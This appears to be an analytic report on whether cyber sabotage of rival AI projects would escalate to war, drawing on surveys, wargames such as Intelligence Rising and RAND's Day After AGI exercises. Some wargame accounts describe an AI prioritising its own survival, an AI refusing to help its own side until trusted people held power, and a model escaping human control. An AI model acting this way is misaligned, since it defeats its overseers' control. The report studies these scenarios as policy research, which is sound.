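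An attack that kills no one can still provoke a strong response. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) experimentally varied the features of an attack and found that Americans support retaliation in kind. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents thought billions of dollars in economic damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less than the fact that it was attacked. The finding on economic damage is probably the most relevant survey result for a target as expensive as a large data center.

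Even espionage can lead many people to want retaliation. After the SolarWinds hack, a Russian spying campaign that reached US government networks, The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a poll of 2,500 Americans. Forty-two percent wanted to retaliate with cyber or physical operations, 42% preferred sanctions, and 15% wanted only a public denunciation or no response.

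Polls that ask what people would call an attack are less useful. In Rasmussen Reports' *Most Voters Consider a Cyberattack an Act of War*, 62% of likely US voters said a major cyberattack by another country should count as an act of war. But people can call an attack war and still try to avoid fighting, as in Harding's game about Russia.

### Secrecy and doubt about the attacker

A country that isn't sure who attacked it risks punishing the wrong one, so it waits for better evidence. Its anger may have faded by the time the evidence arrives.

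Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 people compared pairs of scenarios. In a typical pair, intelligence sources were 70% certain that China was behind one attack and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was behind the other. Participants also saw the proposed retaliation and the chance of escalation, then decided whether to retaliate and against whom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. The published article, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), adds that the effect depends on the suspect's identity and the respondent's political party, so uncertainty may reduce support for retaliation less when the suspect is an obvious rival.

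Doubt about who attacked played no part in the Naval War College players' restraint, but secrecy might still help prevent escalation. Even when both governments know who was responsible, the attacker's denial can let the victim's leaders ignore the attack without looking weak. Sukin and Hedgecock call this deniability and distinguish it from uncertainty. They also say it can have the opposite effect, because a victim who lets deniable attacks pass may invite more of them and so may feel obliged to escalate.

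Their results for the attacker's identity give some support to both. Cadets escalated more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5%) than after attacks by Iran's army (13.5%), though the measure again leaves more room to escalate against insurgents. When Iran's army was responsible, 27% chose a physical attack on Iran. Only 7% did so when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, even though 71% of the cadets in the insurgent group thought those ties were strong.

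A cyber operation is least likely to cause escalation if the victim never discovers it, but secrecy also makes discovery more alarming. Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* (2022) that a government would have to find an intruder in its nuclear command systems during a crisis to panic and escalate, and they consider such a discovery unlikely. Acton, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), is more worried about the consequences of discovery. The victim could mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them before losing them.

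### Reversible effects and unreliable weapons

If an attacker can undo the damage, the victim loses little by waiting and can make a concession knowing that it will get its systems back. US military doctrine similarly states that effects US forces can recall or end may carry a lower risk of retaliation. Support for this argument consists mostly of reasoning and a record of short disruptions, such as Russia's 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, which interrupted service for only a few hours.

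The unreliability of cyberattacks mainly restrains attackers. A planner who can't be sure that a cyberattack will work or stay within its target has reason to choose something more predictable. Kreps and Schneider point out that a government may believe it has a devastating cyber weapon and then discover that the adversary's software makes the weapon useless. Access to the target can also disappear without warning.

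This restraint should end once the attacker trusts the weapon, as it did for most teams that had an exploit in the more serious scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. Some of the caution in older games may therefore have been doubt about an unfamiliar tool, which experience or better technology could remove.

### Cyber operations as a mild signal

*Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2022) offers the most developed theory of how cyber operations could calm a crisis. An accommodative signal combines resolve with reassurance. A leader under pressure to respond can send one by ordering a cyber operation, which satisfies the demand to do something. Because the operation kills nobody and stays largely out of public view, the other government doesn't have to respond, and both leaders can stop there.

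In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, Erica Lonergan illustrates this with events from June 2019. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved a military strike, but he called it off ten minutes beforehand when a general estimated that it would kill 150 people. The press soon reported that the United States had launched a cyberattack on an Iranian database used to target oil tankers. Unnamed officials told reporters that the operation demonstrated strength, but the government did not publicly claim responsibility, and the crisis did not escalate.

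One case can't establish the mechanism. Iran was much weaker and had its own reasons to avoid a war, and Trump might have canceled the strike even without a cyber option. In early 2024, after Iranian-backed militants killed three American service members, the United States reportedly used cyber operations alongside airstrikes rather than in place of them. Lonergan thinks the higher stakes probably explain the difference from the earlier case. If so, cyber operations are less likely to replace force in more serious crises.

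Wargames also offer little evidence for cyber signaling. Schneider's 2018 presentation reports no evidence from wargames that cyber operations make effective signals. It explains that the action is hard to link to an effect and that the signal can look like empty talk. In defense of the Lonergans, an accommodative signal doesn't need to frighten anyone, but the victim still has to recognize it as restrained. Few of the West Point cadets chose this way of avoiding escalation, as only 12% used cyber means to respond to an armed attack.

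Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo say the evidence comes from crises short of war and does not extend well to nuclear crises, in which clarity matters more than ambiguity. Attacking a rival's nuclear command to send a message would be especially dangerous, since a credible message requires a visible and meaningful effect. Any attack on something vital to the victim has a similar problem, because it looks less like a gesture of restraint as the damage increases.

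### Does everyday calm carry over to a crisis?

Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, argues that much of the evidence that cyber operations do not escalate comes from disputes that were not crises. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found no link between them and escalation to crisis or war. But a crisis involves a major national stake, a heightened chance of war and little time to decide, and Fischerkeller finds that none of the cyber disputes in the dataset meets that standard. Researchers who study military disputes have long distinguished them from crises, and one found that only 23% of military disputes included a crisis.

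This seems correct, and it is a serious problem for anyone who cites everyday hacking as proof that sabotage is safe. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They think cyber capabilities have been a pressure-release valve during the relative peace since 1991, but could invite war, perhaps quite quickly, if relations between states worsened.

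Fischerkeller also criticizes the experiments behind the Atlantic Council's claim that cyber operations offer an offramp. Participants chose their general approach before they saw their options, and the researchers had already labeled each option as mild or escalatory. People who wanted to de-escalate then picked cyber options with the mild label. Their choices show what they preferred, but not whether those options would calm a rival. Later experiments by Jensen and colleagues address part of the criticism because the researchers counted the steps people took. But counting steps doesn't show how a rival would perceive them, a limitation Valeriano and Jensen had conceded about their earlier work.

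In a companion essay, *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller describes two ways a cyberattack could make a crisis worse. In inadvertent escalation, the attack goes as planned, but the attacker misjudges how the victim will see it. In accidental escalation, the attack goes wrong, perhaps by spreading to other networks or from a local power grid to a regional one. A government that might accept this as an accident in calm times is more likely to be suspicious during a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) likewise argues that cyber capabilities create new ways for a great-power crisis to become a conventional war.

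Fischerkeller claims that reversibility, which he had praised as a strength in everyday competition, becomes a weakness in a crisis. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. An attacker who can easily undo an attack still has a way out, so the victim may conclude that the attacker isn't fully committed and push harder.

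That argument is deductive, and Fischerkeller acknowledges that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between equally strong nuclear powers. The argument gives good reason not to count on reversible attacks as a way out of a crisis, but it doesn't show that they make escalation likely. It also assumes that the attacker wants the victim to back down, but a saboteur who only wants to delay a project may not need a concession.

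### The attacks that haven't happened

Cyberattacks may have stayed short of war so far because no state has yet used one to destroy something its rival considered vital. When Kreps and Schneider described their survey, the United States had never suffered a large cyberattack that physically damaged its critical infrastructure. An article on cyber escalation in War on the Rocks similarly credits skeptics with explaining why cyber operations have *not yet* led to conventional war, partly by pointing to features that limit the operations' impact.

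Suppose that nuisance attacks never lead to war, while attacks on vital targets lead to war half the time. If states launch only nuisance attacks because they fear the consequences of attacking vital targets, the record will contain no wars. The record would be the same if attacks on vital targets never led to war, so we couldn't tell which is true from more years of the same data.

Wargames can include attacks that no state has tried. The lack of retaliation in the Naval War College games is the strongest reply to the objection, but the worst attacks in those games hit allies, and Harding's groups all wanted to retaliate for deaths at home. The finding of restraint is fairly sound for limited, nonlethal attacks outside a crisis. It is much weaker for an attack that kills people, costs billions or takes away something the victim thinks it can't recover.

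### Conditions to test

Each mechanism depends on a condition that an attack on an AI project may or may not meet.

| Mechanism | Kind of restraint | Condition | Question to ask about an attack on an AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebreak | In response | The victim puts the attack in a different category from physical force | Would leaders compare it to hacking or to bombing? |
| Limited harm | In response | Nobody dies and the economic damage stays modest | Who else depends on the target, and what would the loss cost? |
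| Doubt about the attacker | In response | The victim can't identify the attacker before it must decide | How many states had the motive and the ability? |
| Deniability | In response | Leaders can ignore the attack without looking weak | Could the government keep the damage from its public and its allies? |
| Reversibility | In response | The victim can recover what it values most | Would the project regain its lead as well as its files? |
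| Unreliable weapon | In use | The attacker doubts that the attack will work or stay contained | How confident would the attacker be, and would waiting seem riskier? |
| Accommodative signal | In response | The victim sees the attack as a substitute for something worse | Would it look like the end of the matter or the first step of a larger attack? |
| Everyday calm | Both | Neither side faces a major stake, a high risk of war and a deadline at once | Would either side believe that it had to act before the rival's project finished? |

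## How often did players attack rival AI projects in games about an AI race?

The best evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a facilitated game about a race to advanced AI. Its designers report that players stole each other's research in nearly every game and sometimes sabotaged it. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from winning. The designers have not published a count of sabotage, so these frequencies are the impressions of the three people who ran the games.

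*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The game has gone through five versions for different audiences, according to the *Intelligence Rising* web page of CSER, the Cambridge research center that helped create it. But the core rules barely changed across these 43 games, so it makes sense to discuss them together.

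### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Games last four to five hours, and most have 8 to 12 players, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Each turn represents two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
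2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything, from a treaty to a blockade, but the limit of two forces the team to decide what matters most.
3. Each team divides its AI research effort among projects on a "technology tree", which shows what it must discover before it can build something more advanced.
4. Each team decides whether to keep its policy actions or its research secret.
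5. The facilitator resolves everything at once. No team knows what the others have chosen until it has committed to its own choices, and the facilitator tells teams the results of secret actions privately.

The top level of the technology tree is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It is roughly what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A team that deploys RTAI rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the story usually ends badly for everyone.

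The game also gives each team a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Cyber power measures how well a team can attack and defend computer systems. Teams can raise it through their actions and research, often in secret. The facilitator uses these scores, dice and a good deal of judgment to decide whether an action works. This method is closest to what the UK Ministry of Defence calls semi-rigid adjudication.

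### An attack on Alphabet's project

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which China and Tencent attack Alphabet's RTAI project. Here is how such a turn might go, with some invented details.

China learns that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI, either because the research is public or because Chinese hackers have found out. During the negotiations, the Chinese government and Tencent players sit at the same table and plan together, as they often do. Each team uses one of its two policy actions on a secret joint cyber operation. They want to halt Alphabet's research or, if Alphabet succeeds anyway, be able to steal the result.

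Alphabet and the US government choose their own actions without knowing about the attack. If they expect one, they can use an action to pool their cyber power for defense. Suppose they do, and the facilitator decides that the attack will work on a roll of 4 or higher on a six-sided die, which gives China and Tencent a 50% chance. They roll a 5, and Alphabet's project stops just before it would have produced RTAI.

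Under a different ruling, the attackers might have copied the technology instead. Both sides could then have deployed RTAI in the same turn, each with its own safety roll. Because the same order can lead to sabotage, theft or nothing, anyone counting attacks would have to decide whether to classify each order by the players' intent or by the outcome.

### Who attacked, and when

The facilitators describe frequency mostly in words. "Quite a few games" could mean eight or twenty, so it can't reliably be converted to a percentage.

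| What players did | How often | Was it cyber sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| Stole model weights or secret algorithms | Among the most common events "seen in all games" | No, this is espionage |
| Used cyber power early to steal or sabotage research | "Widely" | Partly, but the facilitators don't separate the two |
| Attacked the front-runner to stop it from reaching RTAI | "Quite a few games" | Sometimes; other attacks used physical force |
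| Invaded Taiwan, mainly over computing power | About a third of the most recent games | No, this is a physical attack |
| Used nuclear weapons | "A few games" | No |

The first row could mean that theft happened in every game or only that it was common across the whole set. Either way, players showed almost no restraint in using cyber espionage. The evidence on sabotage is less clear because Gruetzemacher and colleagues group stealing intellectual property and sabotaging research together as uses of cyber power for espionage. Players clearly did both, but we can't tell how common sabotage was relative to theft.

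Early in the game, governments spied more than companies, though companies often spied too. The spying didn't always involve hacking. In one example, the Chinese government bribes employees of Western AI firms to reveal secret research. The facilitators say states also used such traditional methods to sabotage development.

Late in the game, cyber power often decided who won. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc that was behind in AI research had both a reason to attack and the means. In rare cases, a large enough advantage in cyber power ended the game before anyone built RTAI.

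The runner-up was usually a bloc of a government and a company from the same country, sometimes China with Tencent and sometimes the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft. In another example, the US government and Microsoft attacked a secret Tencent project to build RTAI. So players representing China weren't the only ones willing to attack.

Some of the runner-up's attacks used military force rather than cyber operations. The facilitators describe force as another way for the runner-up to slow the leader near the end, and Axios summarizes their finding as governments sometimes resorting to military action when they see themselves falling behind. "Quite a few games" therefore covers attacks by any means, and the runner-up probably used cyber sabotage in fewer games than that.

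Players also attacked for reasons other than fear of losing. Sometimes two American companies raced each other and neglected safety while both governments stayed mostly out of it, and in some of those games China responded with a physical attack.

The race didn't always lead to attacks. When players portrayed US and Chinese leaders more realistically, it more often ended in last-minute negotiations. But these rarely produced a deal that satisfied both governments, and even when players reached a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, which led to cyber or military conflict in the game's final minutes.

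These players were much quicker to use cyber power than the officials in Schneider's Naval War College games, partly because Schneider counted cyberattacks, while much of the early activity in Intelligence Rising was spying. The timescale also differs. Officials in a crisis may worry that a cyberattack will start a war within days, but a player planning for the next two years may see one as ordinary competition.

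### Fewer broken norms, more instability

Players in many games seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms than using military force. That belief fits the idea of a firebreak, but here it helps explain why players attacked, not how victims responded.

But the facilitators also found that *building up* cyber power could destabilize the game more than building up military power. They suggest this is because teams inevitably build up military power in public but can often build up cyber power in secret.

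The two findings are compatible. If China deploys more troops, the other teams can see this and respond with troops of their own or open negotiations. If China instead spends three turns secretly building up cyber power, the US team has nothing to respond to. It may think it is safely ahead until the facilitator announces that China has copied its best model. The US team then has to make decisions in a race that looks very different from the one it was planning for.

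So a player might choose a cyber operation because it seems mild, even though the secret preparations for it make the overall situation more dangerous. This weakens the case that cyber sabotage would be a safe alternative to war, even if each operation causes little anger.

The evidence that secret cyber power is destabilizing is weaker than the reasoning behind the claim. The game has a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Hostile actions between the United States and China help lower the score, and the facilitators decide what those actions cause. The facilitators' sense that secret cyber power is destabilizing may therefore partly reflect their own rulings.

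### How good is the evidence?

After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill out a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, including espionage and cyber operations, by how strongly they had featured. They did so for only 17 of the 43 games (40%). For the other 26, they had to rely on memory, perhaps helped by a report for the client, which they wrote for about a quarter of all games.

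Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to make the process systematic. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their games to refresh their memory. The facilitators separately listed the patterns they remembered, then met to group them into themes. This is better than relying on one person's recollections, but it doesn't produce a count. The article also gives no totals from the rankings on the forms.

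The three facilitators also weren't independent observers, because they helped design the game, ran it, decided whether attacks succeeded and wrote the article. They had exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their agreement in the final meeting is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had worked separately. They acknowledge all of this.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that community worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such players may be quicker than a real government to believe that RTAI would give its owner a decisive lead, which would make an attack seem more justified. But their worries about a race could also make them more cautious.

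Most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing a Western government or company. The Chinese team's attacks on American projects therefore mostly reflect what Westerners think China would do.

A later game shows how much individual sessions can vary. Perrigo's TIME article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes the game, which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris. The US team tried to slow Chinese AI development by blocking all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both sides kept racing, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model escaped human control and eventually wiped out humanity.

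Perrigo reports no cyberattack on a rival AI project in the Paris game, but one may have taken place, since his article is a magazine feature that leaves out most of the moves. The US team did try to hold back its rival through trade policy. Any count of sabotage should be compared with the use of such alternatives, because a team that can cut off its rival's chips may feel less need to hack its laboratories.

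Government exercises might provide better evidence, but they are secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a process in which officials tried to anticipate how an AI race would unfold, partly through exercises that pitted the United States against China. Sullivan wouldn't disclose how the exercises ended.

### Do the rules produce the attacks?

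Intelligence Rising makes cyber operations attractive in several ways. A team can hack a rival in secret. Accumulating cyber power is one way to win, so a team has a reason to build it up even if it doesn't plan to attack. The technology tree lets teams develop autonomous cyber weapons and automated tools for finding security flaws. In the game's story, RTAI is achievable and enormously valuable, so every team has a reason to care who gets it first.

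A secret operation also seems to face fewer obstacles in the game than some peaceful policies. When the US team tries to nationalize a technology company, the facilitators may require additional checks to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no similar checks for a secret cyberattack. Lawyers, allies and cautious intelligence officials might object to a real attack, so if the game leaves them out, it probably makes sabotage look easier than it would be.

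RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. In this model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for how well one country does.

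| | The rival holds back | The rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We sabotage** | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage gives us 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages us. Whatever the rival does, we do better by sabotaging it, and the same is true for the rival, so each country ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

Now suppose that the attacker loses 2 points for sabotage, because of political opposition at home or expected retaliation. Sabotage then gives us 2 or −1, and holding back is better in both cases, even though the value of winning the race hasn't changed. Constant attacks in a game may therefore reflect the penalty its designers set for attacking more than the race itself.

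RAND's model then adds powerful new weapons, repeated interactions and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition less stable. The model is mathematical and has no players, so it can show that similar behavior follows from certain assumptions, but it can't confirm what players do in Intelligence Rising.

How close the game is to ending may affect a team's decision to attack even more than the price of an attack. A team that attacks on the first turn faces an angry rival for several more turns, but if it waits until the last turn, the session ends before the victim can do much about it. Players usually know roughly when a session will end, so they have good reason to save their most aggressive moves for last, whatever they think about AI.

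It's hard to say how much of the late-game conflict this explains. A government could also realistically attack late because its rival is about to deploy RTAI. In Intelligence Rising, that moment usually coincides with the end of the session, so we can't separate their effects using these games.

One way to separate them is to hide from players which round is the last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler game that lasts at least five rounds and ten on average. Two anonymous players represent rival companies and choose between safe and unsafe development, knowing that the unsafe choice may help them win. In this game, players who fall behind take more risks.

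This supports the idea that falling behind makes people more reckless, even without a facilitator who expects them to be. But the players choose how to develop their own technology, and someone who cuts corners on safety might still be unwilling to sabotage a rival's project.

The rules probably don't fully explain these results. They made hacking available and required fairly few resources for it, but players of Intelligence Rising can use their policy actions for almost anything, and in some games they used them for treaties or joint safety research. Players stole secrets consistently across companies, student groups and think tanks, which suggests they would still do so if some of the rules changed. It is less clear that runners-up would still attack, because those attacks happened in fewer games and often near the end.

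A better test would randomly assign groups to different versions of the game, as SIGNAL did with nuclear weapons. The versions could differ in whether players can conduct cyber operations secretly and whether they know when the game will end. If the runner-up attacked equally often in every version, we could worry much less about the effect of the rules, but the 43 games don't allow that comparison.

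### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the AI 2027 forecast of rapid AI progress, also runs tabletop exercises. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took part in one with about a dozen people. Adler played the AI, while other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented the entire AI safety community. Dice determined that the AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

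Each round of the AI Futures exercises lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace AI 2027 predicts. Small delays matter more in these exercises than in Intelligence Rising, because a cyberattack that delays a project by two months takes up a large part of a round but only a twelfth of a two-year turn. Players should have more reason to consider limited sabotage, though there is no published count to show whether they do.

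AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, from the same group, measures the success of sabotage by how much of the expected acceleration in a rival's AI research the attacker prevents. Suppose AI tools would have raised the rival's research speed from two to four times the normal rate, but sabotage kept it at three times. The attacker prevented half the increase, so the success rate is 50%. The forecast doesn't report results from games, but facilitators could use its measure to report what attacks in their games achieved.

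So far, the evidence from these exercises consists of players' anecdotes. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a session that the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, ran at a conference in November 2024. Mowshowitz first played OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to switch to Elon Musk after losing a power struggle over a combined US AI project on a dice roll. The game ended well, mainly because the AIs had good values, which were also decided by dice.

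He doesn't mention a cyberattack on an AI project. His main lesson was how strongly the players felt pulled to trust their AIs and hand decisions over to them, because otherwise someone else would do it and win. Sabotage might have happened without his mentioning it, but it evidently wasn't what he found most memorable.

In another player's story, the American AI refused to help build more capable systems until people it trusted were in power, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress because the race was continuing. It is unclear from the story whether the AI did so, or by what means. The session raises the possibility that an AI may be willing to attack a rival project even when it won't cooperate with its own side on other things. Intelligence Rising, whose four teams are led by humans, explores this possibility less directly.

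In one exercise, missiles did what a saboteur might have attempted by cyber means. The scenario began about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, and the organizers asked the China player to be unusually competent and worried about AI. This China considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. That seemed to give it reason to attack the leading American projects early, but Kokotajlo thought afterward that it could have played more aggressively.

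During that game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centers and eliminated much of the world's computing power. The player who described the session didn't identify the attacker, so we can't count this as a case of the runner-up attacking the leader. The strikes didn't stop the race, and the AIs eventually won. Taiwan became even more important because each month's new chips now made up a larger share of the remaining computing power.

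## What did players advising a US president choose to do about a Chinese AI lead?

In Cyber Surprise, a scenario in which China suddenly takes the lead in AI for cyber operations, players favored an aggressive response that included acquiring or disrupting China's model. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, ran the scenario six times and reported the results in March 2026. In an earlier RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, players disagreed about how far to go, largely because they disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage.

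All the players in RAND's exercises advised an imaginary US president. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, no team played China, so the players never learned how Beijing would have responded to their recommendations.

### The "Day After" format

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" method decades ago and used it to study nuclear proliferation. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they then took senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries through an imaginary cyber crisis that accompanied a regional conflict. The AGI exercises are a shorter version. RAND publishes its reports on them under the shared title *Infinite Potential*, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain the procedure in the course of describing a scenario called Robot Insurgency:

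1. Ten to 16 players form a simulated Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs the committee on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Players can ask questions, and they assume that the world otherwise looks much as it does today.
3. The players discuss what the crisis means for US security and consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared. They then make a recommendation to the president.
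4. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The expert gives a new briefing, and the players discuss their options again.
5. The facilitator asks the players to look back at their first response and judge it. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

The game takes two hours and requires no preparation. Players represent the interests of their office, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

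RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so a committee that recommends a cyberattack in the first turn should get much the same second briefing as one that recommends a treaty. The exercise is closer to a structured discussion than a wargame by the UK Ministry of Defence's definition. The International Crisis Wargame had the same limitation, but it gave each team a fixed list of actions and recorded which it chose.

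The Day After exercises produce a looser record. Notetakers write down the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans (or "playbooks") they thought the government should write. Analysts look for common themes across the runs. Smith and colleagues sometimes report whether players raised a point in every run or in only two, but the committee didn't necessarily agree with it.

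This makes sense given what RAND wants to learn. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to settle everything beforehand. The exercises are meant to show what officials would need in a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The designers did not intend the results to be used to estimate how often a real government would choose sabotage.

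The prepared courses of action also complicate any estimate. A player who endorses a cyber operation on the staff's list shows less initiative than one who proposes it unprompted, and players may take its presence on the list as a sign that it is feasible and legal. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible for a workshop, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

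Many of the players have never advised a president. Of the 50 players across Robot Insurgency's four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, who would know how meetings to advise a president go. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Other scenarios may have had a different mix, and it would help to know whether officials and analysts gave different advice.

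RAND may already have run enough games for a proper count of how often players choose sabotage. According to Girven, it had run its nine scenarios 52 times by late 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Sytsma's *Infinite Potential* (2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption alone. Six runs of a scenario are few by comparison. Even if a third of all such committees would recommend sabotage, there is about a 9% chance that none of six would.

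### Cyber Surprise

The players advised the president to acquire *or* disrupt China's model, and it is difficult to do both. An American intelligence service with access to the model can copy it quietly and keep watching. Once it disrupts the model, China will probably look for the intruder and close off the access. The president would still have to decide which to try first, and copying has the advantage of showing whether the model is as good as reported by US intelligence.

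"Disrupting" could mean corrupting the model, shutting down the computers that run it, or bombing the data center. Only the first two are cyber sabotage, and it is unclear which of the three the players had in mind. They generally preferred aggressive action, but that doesn't show how many of the six committees would have attacked the model. Cyber Surprise is therefore evidence that people in the role of presidential advisers will consider attacking a rival's model, but not of how often they would choose to.

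The players may also have been trying to protect the country from an attack rather than win a race, since a model that is unusually good at cyber operations is already close to being a weapon. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame attacked the enemy's nuclear command to protect themselves. If Cyber Surprise players reasoned the same way, their advice is weaker evidence of what players would recommend against a training run that might give China an economic or scientific lead in a year.

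The United States in Cyber Surprise is behind in the technology that would help it attack, unlike the runner-up in Intelligence Rising, which often led in cyber power. China could use its model to find intruders in its own networks or to retaliate against American networks. If a disruption failed, the United States would face a stronger and angrier opponent in cyberspace. This seems like a strong argument for caution, and a team playing China would have had good reason to make it.

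### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

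China never takes the lead in the game. The committee first faces a Chinese plan with an ambitious deadline, and then a claim that an American company has already reached the same goal. An American attack on the Chinese program in the first turn would be preventive, meaning that it would be made now because the rival is expected to be much stronger later. By the second turn, China has more reason to sabotage the American company than the Americans have to sabotage the Chinese program, but no one played China.

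Some players wanted "actions to counter China's AI progress", according to RAND's summary, which doesn't mention sabotage. Those actions might include a cyberattack but could equally mean tighter limits on chip exports. The specific proposals in the summary would speed up American AI development. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to better understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it.

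How far players would go depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage. Those who did advocated a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this also influenced how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable. They debated exactly how China could endanger the United States by reaching AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last.

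If the United States could catch up within a year, losing the race would mean one bad year, and the committee would have time to spend a few weeks consulting lawyers and allies. If China's lead were permanent, those weeks could decide the outcome, and a crisis with China might seem like the smaller danger. But the usual procedures are also where someone would be most likely to object to a covert attack.

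Predd and colleagues associate **fear of AI itself** with cooperation rather than with sabotage as a way to slow everyone down. Players who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente, or understanding, with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's.

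Players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require only that a system match humans at every intellectual task, while others stress how rapidly it could become superhuman. Two advisers who believed the same briefing could still disagree about whether to act this week if one expected AGI to be a very capable worker and the other expected it to surpass human abilities within months.

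The players also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. A government can set a 12-month deadline and miss it by years, and a company that wants public support has an incentive to exaggerate. If the Chinese program was going to fail anyway, attacking it would have risked retaliation for no benefit.

It is plausible that players' beliefs about a first-mover advantage shaped their recommendations, but the evidence comes from analysts' notes on a discussion. Players who already favored confronting China may instead have found the first-mover argument convenient. RAND could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that the first country to reach AGI would probably stay ahead for decades, and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year. If the first half recommended more attacks, the belief would be the likely cause.

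### Nobody at the table to retaliate

Leaving out China removes the main drawback of sabotage, which is the risk of retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser thinks a cyberattack has a 60% chance of preventing a Chinese lead and a 50% chance of provoking retaliation. On a scale of harm to the United States, the adviser rates a lasting Chinese lead at 10, a one-year lead at 2 and retaliation at 4.

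| The adviser expects China's lead to last | Average harm the attack prevents | Average harm from retaliation | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| One year | 1.2 | 2 | −0.8 |

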